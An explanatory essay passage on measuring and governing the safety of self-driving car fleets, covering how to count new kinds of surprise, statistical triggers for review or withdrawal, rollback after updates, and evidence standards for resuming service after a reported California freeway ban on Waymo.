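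The rate at which new kinds of surprise appear also shows whether fixing them one at a time can work. Suppose two fleets each meet a surprise every 100,000 miles. The first faces 100 kinds, each of which occurs once in 10 million miles. The second faces 100,000 kinds, each of which occurs once in 10 billion miles. After 100 million miles, both have logged about 1,000 surprises. The first fleet has met nearly every kind, so fixing those would remove nearly all its surprises. The second has met about 1% of its kinds, so fixing those would remove only about 1% of its surprises. The number of new kinds distinguishes the two fleets, even though their total surprises are the same. The second fleet needs fixes that generalise, or a narrower operating domain.

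A company needs to start a new count of surprises when its cars enter a new city or drive through their first winter. It could make its record look better by counting a closed lane, a closed ramp and a police roadblock as one kind of surprise, so someone outside the company should decide which surprises are of the same kind.

### When to withdraw a system

Before releasing a system, a company should decide what would make it withdraw the system, because it has less money and reputation at stake then. If it accepts one failure of a given kind per 10 million miles, a fleet that drives 16 million miles every four weeks would average 1.6 failures per four-week period at that rate. Five or more would occur by chance in only 2.4% of periods. But over a year of 13 periods, the chance of at least one false alarm is 27%, so five failures should trigger an urgent review rather than an automatic withdrawal.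 With six as the trigger, the yearly chance falls to about 8%.

A single occurrence of a failure that could kill several people at once is reason enough to suspend the affected part of the service. A sudden rise in new kinds of surprise after an update is a reason to restore the previous version, which the company should keep ready. Such a rise is easier to notice if the company counts new kinds of surprise for each software release as well as for the whole fleet.

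The conditions for returning to service matter as much. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that the state will lift its ban when Waymo demonstrates "effective corrective actions". That phrase doesn't specify how much evidence is enough, and Waymo had already resumed freeway trips once, in June, based on a repair that didn't last. A stricter condition would be to test the repaired software, with a safety driver on board, on several hundred different lane closures that its developers hadn't seen. If there were no incursions in 300 independent closures, the failure rate would be below about 1% per closure. Whether 1% is low enough depends on how many closures the fleet would encounter in a week.
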